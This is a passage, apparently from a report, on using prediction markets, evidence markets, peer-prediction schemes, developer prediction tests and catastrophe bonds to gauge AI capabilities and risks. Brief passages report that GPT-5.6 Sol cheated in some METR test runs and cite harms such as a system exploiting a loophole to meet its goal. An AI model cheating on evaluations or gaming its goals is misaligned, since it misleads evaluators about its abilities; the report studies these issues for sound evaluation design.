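Traders also bet heavily on when companies will release their models. The Information, a technology news site, reported that bets on one OpenAI model reached nearly $10 million in a week. A smaller Polymarket contract, on whether a new model in the MAI series would appear by 30 April 2026, drew $377,000, according to Struct. Release dates are easy to settle and somewhat useful to a testing body planning its staff time, but the developer picks the date. The Information also reported that traders put an 11% to 15% chance on OpenAI announcing within the following year that it had built artificial general intelligence, a system about as smart as a person. Those contracts depend on what OpenAI chooses to announce, so they can't show whether it lacks such a system or is being cautious about announcing one.

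Contracts on benchmark scores come closer to a capability evaluation. Kalshi lists one on which company will lead the coding table of LiveBench. The benchmark's operators periodically rewrite its questions so that models cannot memorise the answers. According to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led in late August with 85.99 points, two points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and buyers were offering almost 60 cents for a contract on Anthropic. But a panel of eight forecasters gave Anthropic a 35% chance of leading and OpenAI 36.7%.

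The panel also estimated a 9.5% chance that the winner would be a company with no contract. Kalshi did not list Abacus.AI, for example, which was fifth on the table with a modified version of another company's model. If an unlisted company wins, all nine Yes contracts pay nothing. By the panel's estimate, those contracts were together worth about 90 cents, so rescaling their prices to add up to 100% would overstate every listed company's chance.

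Polymarket has contracts on whether any model will reach a given Arena score by the end of the year. Accrue's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* showed $95,000 of trading across five contracts, and $38 on the day of the count. Kalshi's *AISPIKE* sets out similar terms. Because Arena scores come from contests between models, these contracts measure a lead over other models rather than a fixed level of skill.

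Contracts on safety events are much harder to find. The nearest example concerns Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic announced on 9 June 2026 and withdrew three days later because of American export controls. Polymarket traders could bet on whether US customers would get it back by 22 June, 26 June or 1 July, and Struct recorded about $660,000 of trading on the three dates. The prices reflected how quickly traders expected the company and the government to reach an arrangement, and perhaps not how dangerous they thought the model was. Anthropic restored it on 1 July with new safety filters.

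### When the scoring method decides the bet

Testers can score the same model in several defensible ways. If a contract does not specify which one to use, the payout depends on how someone interprets its wording. METR, an American research organisation, estimates a model's "time horizon". This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In June 2026 METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model had cheated. The lowest figure must come from counting those runs as failures, and the highest from counting them as successes. METR did not regard the figures as robust.

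The ARC Prize Foundation got a similar result in September 2026 with ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without training. It scored GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% with its standard test software, which it uses for every developer's models. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's working memory.

Neither exchange needs to have listed the following contracts for them to show the difficulty. Both are illustrative.

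| Contract | Reading | Result | Side that receives $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR reports a time horizon of at least 24 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol | Lowest | 11.3 hours | No |
| | Middle | 71 hours | Yes |
| | Highest | Over 270 hours | Yes |
| ARC Prize reports a score of at least 90% for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | Standard software | 62.7% | No |
| | Software with OpenAI's features | 99.9% | Yes |

A trader who bought 10,000 Yes contracts on Astra at 40 cents would gain $6,000 or lose $4,000 after both scores were public, even though nobody disagreed about what happened in the tests. If the METR contract required 100 hours instead of 24, it would also pay No under the middle reading.

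The ambiguity also makes the price misleading before settlement. Suppose everyone has read METR's three figures and thinks there is a 30% chance that the exchange will use the lowest. The 24-hour contract will trade at about 70 cents, and a newspaper might report a 70% chance that GPT-5.6 Sol can do a day's work. Under *TOPAI*, Kalshi may review the outcome at its sole discretion before paying, so traders in a disputed market of that kind must also guess how Kalshi's staff will read the rules.

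A contract's author could name the test software in the contract. The standard software is better for comparing developers, and ARC Prize uses that score for comparisons. The higher score may be more useful for judging what a dangerous model could do. The simplest solution is to list a contract for each. Cheating is harder to handle because the author has to write the rule before anyone knows how the model will cheat or how often. The best available rule is probably to name one of the tester's published figures, such as the one that counts cheating as failure, and to refund everyone if the tester does not publish it.

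### Delphi: a market that ran its own tests

Gensyn tried to avoid depending on somebody else's leaderboard with Delphi, a market on open-source AI models that opened in December 2025. *What is Delphi?* describes the early version. Gensyn chose a benchmark and a list of models, then tested the models in several rounds. Traders bought stakes in the models they expected to win, at prices set by the LMSR, and could sell between rounds as results arrived. After the last round, traders who held stakes in the winning model received a payout. This design has an advantage over a monthly Arena contract because a market maker always quotes a price and the tests happen on schedule.

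Traders in Delphi's test phase used tokens with no monetary value. Gensyn reported "millions" in trading volume during this phase, but that means little because traders had no capital at risk. Neither Gensyn's accounts nor the press report of the main launch gives any model's price or names a developer, customer or official who used the prices to make a decision. Delphi therefore showed that software can run such a market, but offers no evidence that its prices were accurate or useful.

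Delphi had changed by its main launch on 22 April 2026, when Gensyn (2026) presented it as an "information market" on which creators could set questions of many kinds. A note on Gensyn's *Introducing Delphi* now marks the description of the model markets as out of date. The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform* (2026) reported that a market's creator earns 1.5% of its trading volume if it settles successfully, and Gensyn's network takes another 0.5%. Only invited creators could open markets at first. The fee gives creators a reason to choose questions that many people want to bet on, which are unlikely to include technical questions about one model's abilities.

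An AI model now decides the market outcomes. The market's creator chooses the model before the market opens, and its parameters cannot change afterwards. Anyone can rerun the model to confirm that it gave the reported ruling, but a rerun would repeat any mistake.

### Trading as the test

Some researchers have used trading to measure the models themselves. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six language models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model received current prices, its positions and notes on its past mistakes. It could search the web and buy or sell in 29 series of markets, including weather, politics, sport and AI rankings. It could put at most 15% of its account into one market. The researchers valued open positions at the price at which the model could sell them immediately.

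All six lost money on Kalshi. Zhipu AI's GLM-4.7 lost the least, at 16.0%, and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast lost the most, at 30.8%. An early version of xAI's Grok 4.20 was ahead after 34 days and had at one point been up 15.5%, but it finished down 20.0%.

Zhang and colleagues argue that profit is a demanding test. A model cannot have memorised the result of an event that has not happened, and to make money it has to be right where other traders are wrong. Winning repeatedly on contracts bought at 20 cents would be evidence of skill, whereas winning on one bought at 99 cents shows very little.

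Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) object in *Foresight Arena* that profit depends on timing, bet size and appetite for risk as well as forecasting skill. Prediction Arena's results from Polymarket, where models traded real money from 9 February and could choose their markets, support this objection. Grok 4.20 won 71.4% of its settled bets but lost 1.85% of its money, while GLM-4.7 won 10.5% and lost 0.09%. The best return among the six models was 0%, from Grok 4.1 Fast, which made no trades on Polymarket and had come last on Kalshi.

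Trading costs add to the problem. Suppose a contract has a fair value of 49 cents, and a model can buy it at 50 and sell it at 48. Kalshi's fee at that price is 1.75 cents, so a model that forecasts exactly as well as the market pays 51.75 cents for something worth 49, an expected loss of about 5%. If it stakes its whole account on five such trades in a row, its expected loss is about 24%, which happens to match the average loss of the six models on Kalshi. Losses of that size can come from trading too often without special insight, and don't necessarily mean that the forecasts were bad.

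Foresight Arena asks for probabilities instead of trades. In each round an AI agent receives a set of Polymarket questions and submits a sealed probability for each, which it reveals only after the deadline, so it cannot copy its rivals. A program on a blockchain records the forecasts and computes the scores. The agent receives a Brier score, and an "Alpha score" that compares it with the market:

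α = (b − x)² − (p − x)².

The Alpha score is (b − x)² − (p − x)², where b is the market price at the deadline, p is the agent's probability, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the market is at 0.60, the agent forecasts 0.80 and the event happens, the agent scores 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12. An agent that copies the market price always scores zero. If the true probability is q, the average score is (b − q)² − (p − q)², so the agent does best on average by reporting its honest probability, as it does under Hanson's rule. The agent places no bets, so bet size does not affect the score.

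The drawback is that it takes many questions. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that about 350 settled forecasts are needed for an 80% chance of detecting an average Alpha of 0.02, and roughly 1,400 for 0.01. Even a perfect forecaster would reach 0.02 only if the market's prices were typically wrong by about 14 percentage points. A few dozen questions over a month are too few to rank good models reliably, whether by Alpha or by profit. Foresight Arena has not ranked any models yet. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov describe their published results as a simulation in the abstract and a live evaluation in the introduction, and promise live results in a later version.

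AI forecasting has advanced since the Prediction Arena trial. According to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, two AI systems took the top places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition, in September 2026, and one company founder used AI tools to turn $35 into $1.9 million on Kalshi in seven months. The founder's gain is weak evidence because newspapers rarely report on people who lost money on similar bets. The competition result is more persuasive, but it concerns forecasting, which is only one of the abilities that safety testers care about.

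In a small pilot, *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Michael Todasco (2025) had six language models answer 100 mathematics and logic questions and asked three models to predict which answers would be correct. The predictors gave only a yes or no in one version and also staked an invented currency in the other. They were right 79.1% of the time without stakes and 81.5% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Predictions backed by 40,000 coins or more were right about 99% of the time, compared with about 74% for those backed by fewer than 1,000. This does not show that betting was necessary, because Todasco did not ask the predictors without stakes for a probability, which might have revealed the same confidence. The questions also had checkable answers, so every bet could settle immediately.

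## Settling bets when no public event gives the answer

Contracts on a leaderboard can settle because somebody publishes a ranking every day. Most questions that a testing body would ask have no scheduled public answer. Somebody has to gather and judge evidence to learn whether a model would help a novice do harm, or which of two models is better at a particular job. Researchers have proposed several ways to run bets on such questions. A sponsor can test a random few of the questions, settle on evidence that traders supply, pay early traders according to what a later trader reports, or refund every bet unless a stated condition comes true.

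### Testing a random few

Suppose a sponsor has ten models and ten harmless laboratory tasks, and wants to know for each pair whether novices using the model do much better than novices with only a search engine. That makes 100 questions. A proper trial of each costs $50,000, and the sponsor can afford ten. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

1. The sponsor opens a market on every question and announces that it will test ten.
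2. Trading closes, and only then does the sponsor draw ten questions at random.
3. It runs the ten trials and pays the bets on those questions.
4. It refunds the bets on the other 90.

The sponsor gets prices on 100 questions and pays $500,000 for trials instead of $5 million. The prices on the 90 untested questions are still useful because traders did not know, while trading, which questions would be tested.

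However, traders now have less reason to work on each question. In the LMSR market with b = $1,000, a trader who rightly moved the price from 0.50 to 0.80 expected to gain $193. If the question has only a one-in-ten chance of counting, she expects to gain $19, so she will skip it if working out the answer takes $100 worth of her time.

The sponsor can restore the trader's $193 expected profit by raising b to $10,000. Its greatest possible loss stays at about $69,000, because it risks $6,931 on each of ten questions instead of $693 on each of 100. But the trader must put up $9,163 instead of $916 to move one price to 0.80. Nine times out of ten she only gets her money back, and one time in fifty she loses all of it. The standard deviation of her result rises from about $554 to about $1,846. Under the risk formula that Tomei and colleagues use, with λ at 0.1, the $916 bet with certain settlement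 is worth about $137 to her on its own, while the $9,163 bet that depends on the draw is worth about $8. Betting on many questions would spread the risk, but trading like this on all 100 would tie up more than $900,000.

Random audits also save money only if traders already know something or can find it out cheaply. If traders had to run their own $50,000 trial for each question, they would need to expect at least $50,000 from each market. The sponsor would then expect to pay out $5 million, plus $500,000 for the official trials, when running all 100 trials itself would cost $5 million. The method makes sense when many people have used the models for months and nobody has collected what they learned.

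### What happened when scientists bet on replications

Replication markets offer the best evidence on whether specialists' bets can predict the answers to questions like these. In several large projects, researchers repeated published experiments with new participants, and other researchers bet beforehand on whether each result would replicate. A contract typically paid out if the new study found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original.

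Gordon (2019) pooled four of these projects. If a price above 50 cents counts as a forecast of success, the markets correctly predicted the outcomes of 75 of 103 replications (73%). Their Brier score was 0.192, compared with 0.25 for always forecasting 50%. Accuracy varied between projects. The University of Innsbruck reported that markets predicted 18 of 21 replications correctly (86%) in a project on social science experiments, while *Predicting replication outcomes in the Many Labs 2 study* (Forsell, Viganola and colleagues, 2019) reported 75%.

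Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, came closest to a random audit. They let 162 social scientists trade on 41 online experiments and told them in advance that they would repeat the 12 with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two drawn at random from the 17 in between. The random draw gave traders a reason to trade on studies they expected to finish in the middle. The researchers also divided the payoffs on each study by its chance of selection, which multiplied payoffs on the middle studies by 8.5.

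Ten of the top 12 studies replicated, compared with four of the bottom 12. Because the groups are so small, the true rates could be anywhere from 52% to 98% for the top group and from 10% to 65% for the bottom group. A testing body could still adopt the same rule by testing every model that traders thought most dangerous, plus a random few of the rest so that traders took the low prices seriously too.

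Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, ran markets on classic psychology experiments and also reported results for the four pooled projects. In each case, the organisers first surveyed the researchers for their probabilities. A correlation of 1 between forecasts and outcomes would mean that the forecasts separated successes from failures perfectly, and 0 would mean that they were useless.

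| Markets | Studies repeated | Correlation of prices with outcomes | Correlation of survey answers with outcomes | Average price minus share that replicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four earlier projects, pooled | 103 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 14 points |
| Holzmeister and colleagues | 26 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 5 points |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues | 28 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 13 points |

The prices were informative, but they were too optimistic each time and, except in the most recent set, only a little better than the survey. Chandrashekar and colleagues conclude that markets should complement replications but cannot replace them. In both their study and that of Holzmeister and colleagues, the organisers gave traders $50 to start with, so nobody lost their own money. These results are therefore weak evidence about what would change if traders had to risk their own.

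A simple statistical rule might predict which studies will replicate nearly as well as a market does. *Prediction Markets of Replicability* (2021), a post on the blog Replication Index, criticises the enthusiasm for an early set of markets that covered just 41 studies. One rule based on the original statistics would have classified 28 of the 41 correctly (68%), though it identified only five of the 15 that replicated. A looser rule, which predicted success for any result with a p-value below 0.005, identified ten. Automated forecasting can be harder than this. According to the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*, ten teams used automated methods to forecast 132 claims in the first round of a contest launched in 2025, and none beat a Brier score of 0.25.

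SCORE, a programme funded by the American defence research agency DARPA, applied forecasting to a much larger collection of studies. It drew claims from 3,900 papers, and two teams, one of them called Replication Markets, gathered experts' judgements of those claims (the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*). *Collection of Papers Reporting SCORE Outcomes* (2026), a notice from the Population Association of America, describes the experts as reasonably accurate and reports that about half of the attempted replications succeeded.

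Traders in replication markets could read the original paper, with its sample size and statistics, and draw on years of experience with similar studies. Traders betting on a new AI model would have less information. They would also be betting on the result of the official trial, so if the trial tends to miss abilities that a model has, prices that accurately predict its result will miss them too.

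### Evidence markets

A sponsor who can't afford an official test could let the traders supply one. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) describes a market in which people submit test questions as well as bets, and the questions determine who wins. Two of its four authors work at Gensyn, the company that built Delphi. Gensyn's *Markets That Explain Themselves* gives the example of a market on whether GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.6 is better at reviewing indemnification clauses in contracts.

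1. The market's creator puts up a subsidy and chooses K, the number of pieces of evidence needed to settle the market.
2. Anyone can buy shares in a model, submit a test question with its correct answer, or do both. A lawyer who never bets could submit a clause that GPT-5 misreads.
3. A judge decides whether to accept each question, and every model answers the accepted ones.
4. After K questions, the software works out θ_i, the share of them that model i answered correctly. It then draws a winner at random, giving model i the probability exp(θ_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(θ_j/τ).
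5. Shares in the winning model pay $1 each.

The formula in step 4 is a softmax, and its temperature, τ, controls how much luck is involved. Suppose K is 100, model A answers 70 questions correctly, and model B answers 55. A then wins 82% of the time if τ = 0.1 and 54% of the time if τ = 1.

People who submit good questions get paid through a change to the LMSR. Its fixed b becomes β(R), which falls as R, the total quality of the evidence, rises. A trader who changes the forecast from q_(t−1) to q_t receives

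β(R_t) ln q_t − β(R_(t−1)) ln q_(t−1),

where both forecasts are for the model that eventually wins. On average this equals

β(R_(t−1)) D(q_t‖q_(t−1)) + [β(R_(t−1)) − β(R_t)] H(q_t).

The first part is the ordinary reward for correcting the price. The second part pays for evidence. In it, H(q) = −Σ_i q_i ln q_i measures how uncertain the forecast is. If a question lowers β from $1,000 to $950 when the market gives two models 50% each, the person who submitted it earns about $35 on average. If the market already gives one model 95%, the same question earns about $10. A contributor who doesn't change the forecast never loses money.

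One proposal is to score a question by dividing the number of models that get it wrong by the number that get it right, with a score of zero if no model gets it right. Among four models, a question that only one can answer scores 3, and a question that three can answer scores a third. This is sensible for choosing a product, but less suited to safety. Evidence markets can show which model is more capable, but a government may need to know whether any model has reached a dangerous level of capability. If every model could help a novice with some dangerous step, the question that revealed it would score zero.

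Hossain and colleagues prove that the creator can lose at most β(R_0) ln n, where R_0 is the quality at the start and n is the number of models, as in an ordinary LMSR. If an outside event settles the market, traders do best by reporting their honest beliefs and submitting all their evidence. If the evidence itself settles the market, this holds only approximately, because a trader who owns shares in A might hide a question that A gets wrong. By hiding evidence, a trader who holds |E| of the K pieces of evidence can shift her own forecast of the result by at most |E|/(τK), summed over all the models. The creator can make this bound as small as it likes by raising τ.

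Raising τ makes the outcome of a bet more random. If τ is 1, a model that gets every question right beats one that gets every question wrong only 73% of the time. In the earlier example, with b at $1,000, a trader who knows the final scores will be 70 and 55 can expect to make about $218 if τ is 0.1 but only about $3 if τ is 1. The guarantee on payoffs, as opposed to forecasts, requires a much higher τ. Suppose one trader holds a tenth of the evidence in a two-model market with β starting at $1,000, and the creator wants proof that she can't gain more than $10 by hiding any. The paper's formula puts τ at about 42, and then even a perfect model beats one that gets everything wrong just 50.6% of the time. The formula covers the worst case, and the actual gain from hiding evidence is probably far smaller.

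Gensyn replies that the draw exists only to pay people, so anyone who wants to know which model is better can ignore it and read the scores. That is a fair answer, but it makes the price, which was the reason to use a market, nearly uninformative. The market then serves only as a subsidised way to collect test questions. The collection may be valuable, but developers can train on the questions once they are public, so it will become less useful over time, like any other benchmark.

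The proofs also assume that traders already have their evidence, pay nothing to get it, and may hide it but not invent it. They further assume that each piece of evidence either supports a model or does not, and that the quality score is accurate. These assumptions fit a lawyer with an awkward clause in her files quite well, but they don't fit an AI evaluator who must spend $50,000 on a trial. The paper lists the cost of evidence as an open problem.

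### Who checks the evidence

If people earn money for evidence, some of them will make it up. Hossain and colleagues therefore use a language model to check traders' questions. It checks whether each one is irrelevant, wrong or a copy of an earlier one, then accepts or rejects it and gives its reasons. They don't let traders check each other's questions, because a trader who owns shares in A has a reason to reject anything that hurts A.

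For a limited time after the ruling, anyone can challenge it by staking money. If several people want to, an auction picks the one who stakes the most. The challenger writes a counter-argument, and the judge rules again based on the whole history. If the judge reverses the ruling, the challenger gets the stake back with a small reward. Otherwise, the platform keeps the stake. Minor mistakes will often stand because a challenge is worthwhile only if the challenger is very likely to win. With a hypothetical $500 stake and $100 reward, she would have to be at least 83% sure, unless overturning the ruling would also help her other bets.

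The appeal also goes to the model that made the mistake, so a written argument may not help if that model misunderstands the field. The authors acknowledge that the judge is a central point of failure and expect better models to make fewer errors. They report no trial of the market, so nobody knows how well the judge would perform when traders had real money at stake and time to look for its weaknesses. If one of the companies being compared had built the judge, traders would have another reason to distrust it.

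Existing exchanges already rely on judgement, as Gensyn points out. In mid-2025, Polymarket users bet hundreds of millions of dollars on whether Ukraine's President Zelensky had worn a suit. The result changed from yes to no over nine days of disputes, and a vote weighted by holdings of a crypto token decided it. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, propose to improve such votes by paying people to take part, making them stake money on their answers, and reviewing selected results afterwards. They prove that manipulation would not be profitable in any market that their system settles, and calculate that modest rewards would be enough for 99% of the markets it admits. However, while voters can look at a photograph of a suit, few of them could judge whether a set of instructions would help somebody make a toxin.

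### Paying early traders by a later trader's report

If the sponsor has no test at all, only a group of people who each know a little, it can use "peer prediction", which pays people according to how their answers compare with other people's. The simplest version pays for agreement, which encourages everyone to give the answer they expect from others. An evaluator who had found a flaw that nobody else knew about would earn the most by not reporting it.

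Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a version meant to reward her for speaking up. Traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and report a probability. After each report the market closes with a fixed probability α, so nobody knows who will be last. The final few traders, k of them, receive a flat fee. Everyone else is scored as in Hanson's rule, but against the last trader's report r instead of the truth:

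b Σ_i r_i ln(q_(t,i) / q_(t−1,i)).

Suppose b is $1,000 and a trader moves the forecast from 0.50 to 0.70. The first trader earns $167 if the last trader reports 0.80 and loses $87 if the last trader reports 0.50.

The market uses the last trader's forecast in place of the true answer because she has seen everyone else's forecasts and has information of her own. An early trader could still try to mislead her, but any one report has less influence on her forecast as more independent information arrives in between. Srinivasan and colleagues give a formula for how many later traders are needed to limit this influence. If each later trader has a clue that points to the right answer 70% of the time, 45 of them are enough to reduce an early trader's influence on the last forecast to one percentage point. If the clues are right 90% of the time, 11 traders are enough.

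Under certain assumptions, honest reporting is then an equilibrium, meaning it is each trader's best choice if she expects everyone else to be honest. The traders must be rational and indifferent to risk, and they must agree on the probabilities before they receive their clues. The clues must also be independent of each other given the truth. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) argues that honesty in any self-resolving market requires agreement on the initial probabilities. Independence may be a bigger problem with AI, because 45 people who have all read the same report from the developer have only one clue between them.

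People could also settle on a different equilibrium and agree on something false. The design prevents the simplest version of this, because a trader who repeats the previous forecast earns nothing, but a trader who dissents can still lose money. Suppose the first trader moves the forecast probability that a model could help a novice from 0.50 to 0.05, and everybody expects everybody else to go along with it. A later trader has tested the model, thinks the probability is 0.60 and reports that. If the others ignore her and the last report is 0.05, she loses about $698. In a market settled by a real test, she would expect to make about $1,145.

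Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-resolving information markets*, suggest this might not happen, because the only thing all the traders can be sure of having in common is the question itself, so they will take it at face value and bet on what they think is true. In their laboratory experiment, people traded in much the same way as in ordinary markets, and a second experiment by Ahlstrom-Vij (2020), in *Self-resolving information markets*, found that the two kinds of market were about equally accurate. With AI, though, traders often also share a safety report in which the developer has published its own answer, and they might well converge on that.

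A small chance of a real test would give dissenters some protection. In the example above, the dissenting trader would need at least a 38% chance that a test, rather than the last report, will decide her payment. If the sponsor can test only 5% of the questions, it would have to pay about 12 times as much on those as on the rest to give her the same incentive.

### Bets that depend on a decision

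Governments and developers also want to know what would happen if they released a model. A conditional market might offer a contract that pays $1 if a serious incident follows within six months of the model's release and refunds everyone if the developer never releases it. The contract's price should be the probability of an incident given release, which can be very different from the effect of releasing the model.

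Suppose, with invented figures, that a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. If released, a safe model has a 2% chance of causing an incident and a dangerous one has a 40% chance. The developer runs private tests and releases 90% of safe models but 10% of dangerous ones. Traders know these figures but not the test results.

| What an official might want to know | Chance of an incident |
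|---|---|
| The model is released after the developer's usual checks (the market's price) | 5.8% |
| The model is released whatever the tests showed | 21% |
| The developer wanted to hold the model back, and officials persuade it to release | 36% |

The price of 5.8 cents is a correct forecast. But an official who took it as the risk of release and pressured a reluctant developer to release would underestimate the risk by a factor of six, because the developer's reluctance is a sign that the tests went badly.

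A market can also make a helpful policy look harmful. Srinivasan and colleagues give the example of a health measure that governments adopt only when many people are dying. Even if the measure saves lives, a market might correctly predict more deaths with it than without it. Markets on AI safeguards could mislead in the same way if companies apply the strictest safeguards to their most dangerous models.

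This distortion arises because the decision-maker knows things the traders don't. An authority could avoid it by promising to decide on the price alone, but that would give traders a different reason to mislead it. Suppose it will release a model if the price of an incident is below 10 cents. The price is now 5 cents, and one trader knows the true risk is 20%. If she moves the price to 20 cents, the authority blocks the release and she gets a refund. If she stops at 9 cents, the authority releases the model and she expects to make about $83, with b at $1,000. *Carroll Mechanisms* cites a proof by Othman and Sandholm that in some markets of this kind, even a neutral, fully informed trader can gain by causing a worse decision.

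The usual remedy is to give every option some chance of being chosen, as Holzmeister and colleagues did when they picked two studies at random. An authority would sometimes have to choose by lottery, and pay more when it did. Nobody should use a lottery to decide whether to release a possibly dangerous model, but a company could reasonably use one for smaller choices, such as which of two monitoring systems to use for which customers. A conditional market on those choices would measure something closer to their effect.

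### Scoring evaluators on their predictions

Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), proposes in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* that a testing body ask evaluators to predict the results of tests they have not yet run. This "prediction evaluation" needs neither a market nor a public event. It begins when a developer applies for permission to release a model and submits its own test results.

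1. The regulator writes a new set of tests on the same kind of task, with a wider range of inputs.
2. It puts the developer's staff in a controlled setting where they cannot run the new tests on the model.
3. It describes each test, and the staff say whether the model will pass.
4. Somebody runs the tests, and the regulator compares the results with the predictions.

Developers who predict badly don't understand how their test results carry over to new situations, so the regulator has less reason to believe their other safety claims. It could then ask for more tests, require closer monitoring or block the release.

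Chan raises several doubts about his own idea. The regulator might learn more by running the extra tests and ignoring the predictions. Hardly anyone may be able to predict a model's behaviour well, in which case there is little point in scoring individual developers. The regulator must also tell the developer enough about the tests to make prediction possible without making it easy.

Yes-or-no predictions are a crude measure of a developer's understanding. If the model passes 90% of the tests, a developer who always predicts a pass will be right 90% of the time without understanding the model. Chan's suggestion to compare the developer with a control group that knows only basic facts, such as the model's size, would help. The regulator would also need many tests. If passes and failures are equally common, it takes about 200 tests to reliably distinguish a developer who is right 60% of the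 time from one who is guessing.

Underestimating a model is more dangerous than overestimating it, so a regulator might penalise underestimates more heavily. Chan warns that developers would then exaggerate what their models can do. If a wrong "no" is penalised nine times as heavily as a wrong "yes", a developer should say yes whenever it thinks the model has more than a 10% chance of passing. Chan suggests also grading the developer's reasoning, or penalising developers who repeatedly overestimate. The regulator could instead ask for probabilities and score them with the Brier or logarithmic rule. It could still be cautious by acting on a 10% chance of a dangerous ability, without giving the developer a reason to misreport that chance.

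## Catastrophe bonds for harm caused by AI

Catastrophe bonds pay out on damage, unlike prediction markets on AI, which mostly pay out on rankings, scores and release dates. Insurers and governments use these bonds to raise money in advance for hurricanes and earthquakes. Several researchers want AI developers to sell them too, partly so that the return investors demand will show how risky they think each developer is.

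### From sale to repayment

Take an insurer that wants $100 million of protection against hurricanes for three years. (The figures are illustrative.)

1. The insurer, known as the sponsor, sets up a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to issue this bond.
2. A specialist firm simulates many possible hurricane seasons and estimates the expected loss at 2% of the principal a year.
3. Investors buy the bond for $100 million. The vehicle puts their money into safe assets, which earn 4% a year.
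4. The sponsor pays a premium of 6% a year, so investors receive 10% in all.
5. If a hurricane meets the trigger, the vehicle hands some or all of the $100 million to the sponsor, and the investors lose it.
6. If no hurricane meets it within three years, the investors get their principal back.

Investors can often sell the bond to one another in the meantime, and its price falls when a storm approaches.

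Hurricane Melissa triggered a full payout of $150 million to Jamaica in October 2025 on a catastrophe bond from 2024, according to the World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026). In May 2026 the World Bank issued a $200 million replacement, which covers four hurricane seasons. One fund manager expected sales across the whole catastrophe bond market to reach about $24 billion in 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Hedge Fund Fermat Calls Surge in Cat-Bond Sales Breathtaking* (2026).

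The sponsor knows the investors can pay because the vehicle already holds their money. This security is expensive because the $100 million in the example backs only one promise. An insurer can use the same capital to back promises to many customers, since few of them will claim at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, gives this expense as the reason catastrophe bonds supply only a very small share of cover in other markets.

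Like insurers, the investors charge extra for bearing risk, so their 6% premium is three times the expected loss. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil 2026) gives the usual ratio of premium to expected loss as roughly two to five, with higher values for new or poorly understood risks. Someone who knew only the 6% premium could therefore put the expected loss anywhere from 1.2% to 3%.

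### What makes a bond pay

Catastrophe bonds use three main kinds of trigger. An indemnity trigger depends on the sponsor's own losses, so investors must wait for claims to come in and trust the sponsor's accounts. An industry-loss trigger depends on the total losses of all insurers. Allianz used one for a 2024–2026 bond on European windstorms. A parametric trigger depends on a measurement, such as wind speed or the magnitude of an earthquake. It allows quick payment and leaves little room for dispute, but the measurement may not match the damage, a problem called basis risk.

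Each kind could have an AI version. The thresholds in this table are invented.

| Trigger | Possible AI version | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Indemnity | Courts order the developer to pay more than $500 million for one incident | Judgments can take years, and a developer might settle out of court |
| Industry loss | Insurers' total losses from AI incidents pass $5 billion in a year | One developer's accident costs investors in another developer's bond |
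| Parametric | A widely used model is offline for 72 hours | An outage may do little damage, and a model can do great damage while online |

Reti and Weil suggest combining two payout triggers. A measured technical failure would move the money into escrow, an account neither side can draw on, and the final payment would wait for a court to confirm that the developer was liable.

Investors also buy catastrophe bonds that cover disasters caused by people. The trade news site Artemis reports that in 2026 the insurer AXA XL obtained the first catastrophe bond to cover terrorism in the United States, and that British and French terrorism insurers had sponsored terrorism bonds earlier. Bonds of this kind remain a small part of the market.

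### The AI risk bond

*AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, 2026) proposes a version of catastrophe bonds for developers of present-day AI systems. It considers harms such as a chatbot falsely accusing a real person of taking part in a riot, or a system meeting its stated goal by exploiting a loophole.

1. The developer writes its own trigger, which states what kind of bad outcome counts and how severe it must be.
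2. An accredited auditor examines the system and the trigger and produces a risk rating.
3. Investors buy the bond, and their principal goes into escrow.
4. If the event happens, the escrowed money goes directly to the victims. Otherwise the investors get their principal back with a return.

The proposal deliberately contains no standard list of triggers. Papyshev and colleagues argue that outsiders cannot foresee how an AI system will misbehave, and that any list would soon be out of date. They expect investors to demand a higher return if a bond's trigger is lenient, narrow or vague.

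Their model of the price starts with Z, the impact of the AI system, which is positive if the system does good and negative if it does harm. Investors believe that Z follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with its centre at μ and a width set by s. The trigger is a negative number, τ, and investors lose everything if Z is at or below it. The probability of that is

p = 1 / (1 + exp((μ − τ)/s)).

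An investor with one unit of capital can buy a safe asset, which returns r, or the AI bond, which returns nothing if the trigger is met and R otherwise. She values an amount of money w at 1 − exp(−aw), where a larger a means a stronger dislike of risk. The safe asset is worth 1 − exp(−ar) to her. If the trigger has probability p of being met, the bond is worth (1 − p)(1 − exp(−aR)), because losing everything has a value of zero.

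If the bond were worth more, investors would rush to buy it and drive its return down. If it were worth less, nobody would buy it until the return rose. The return settles where the two values are equal:

(1 − p)(1 − exp(−aR)) = 1 − exp(−ar).

Dividing by 1 − p and rearranging gives

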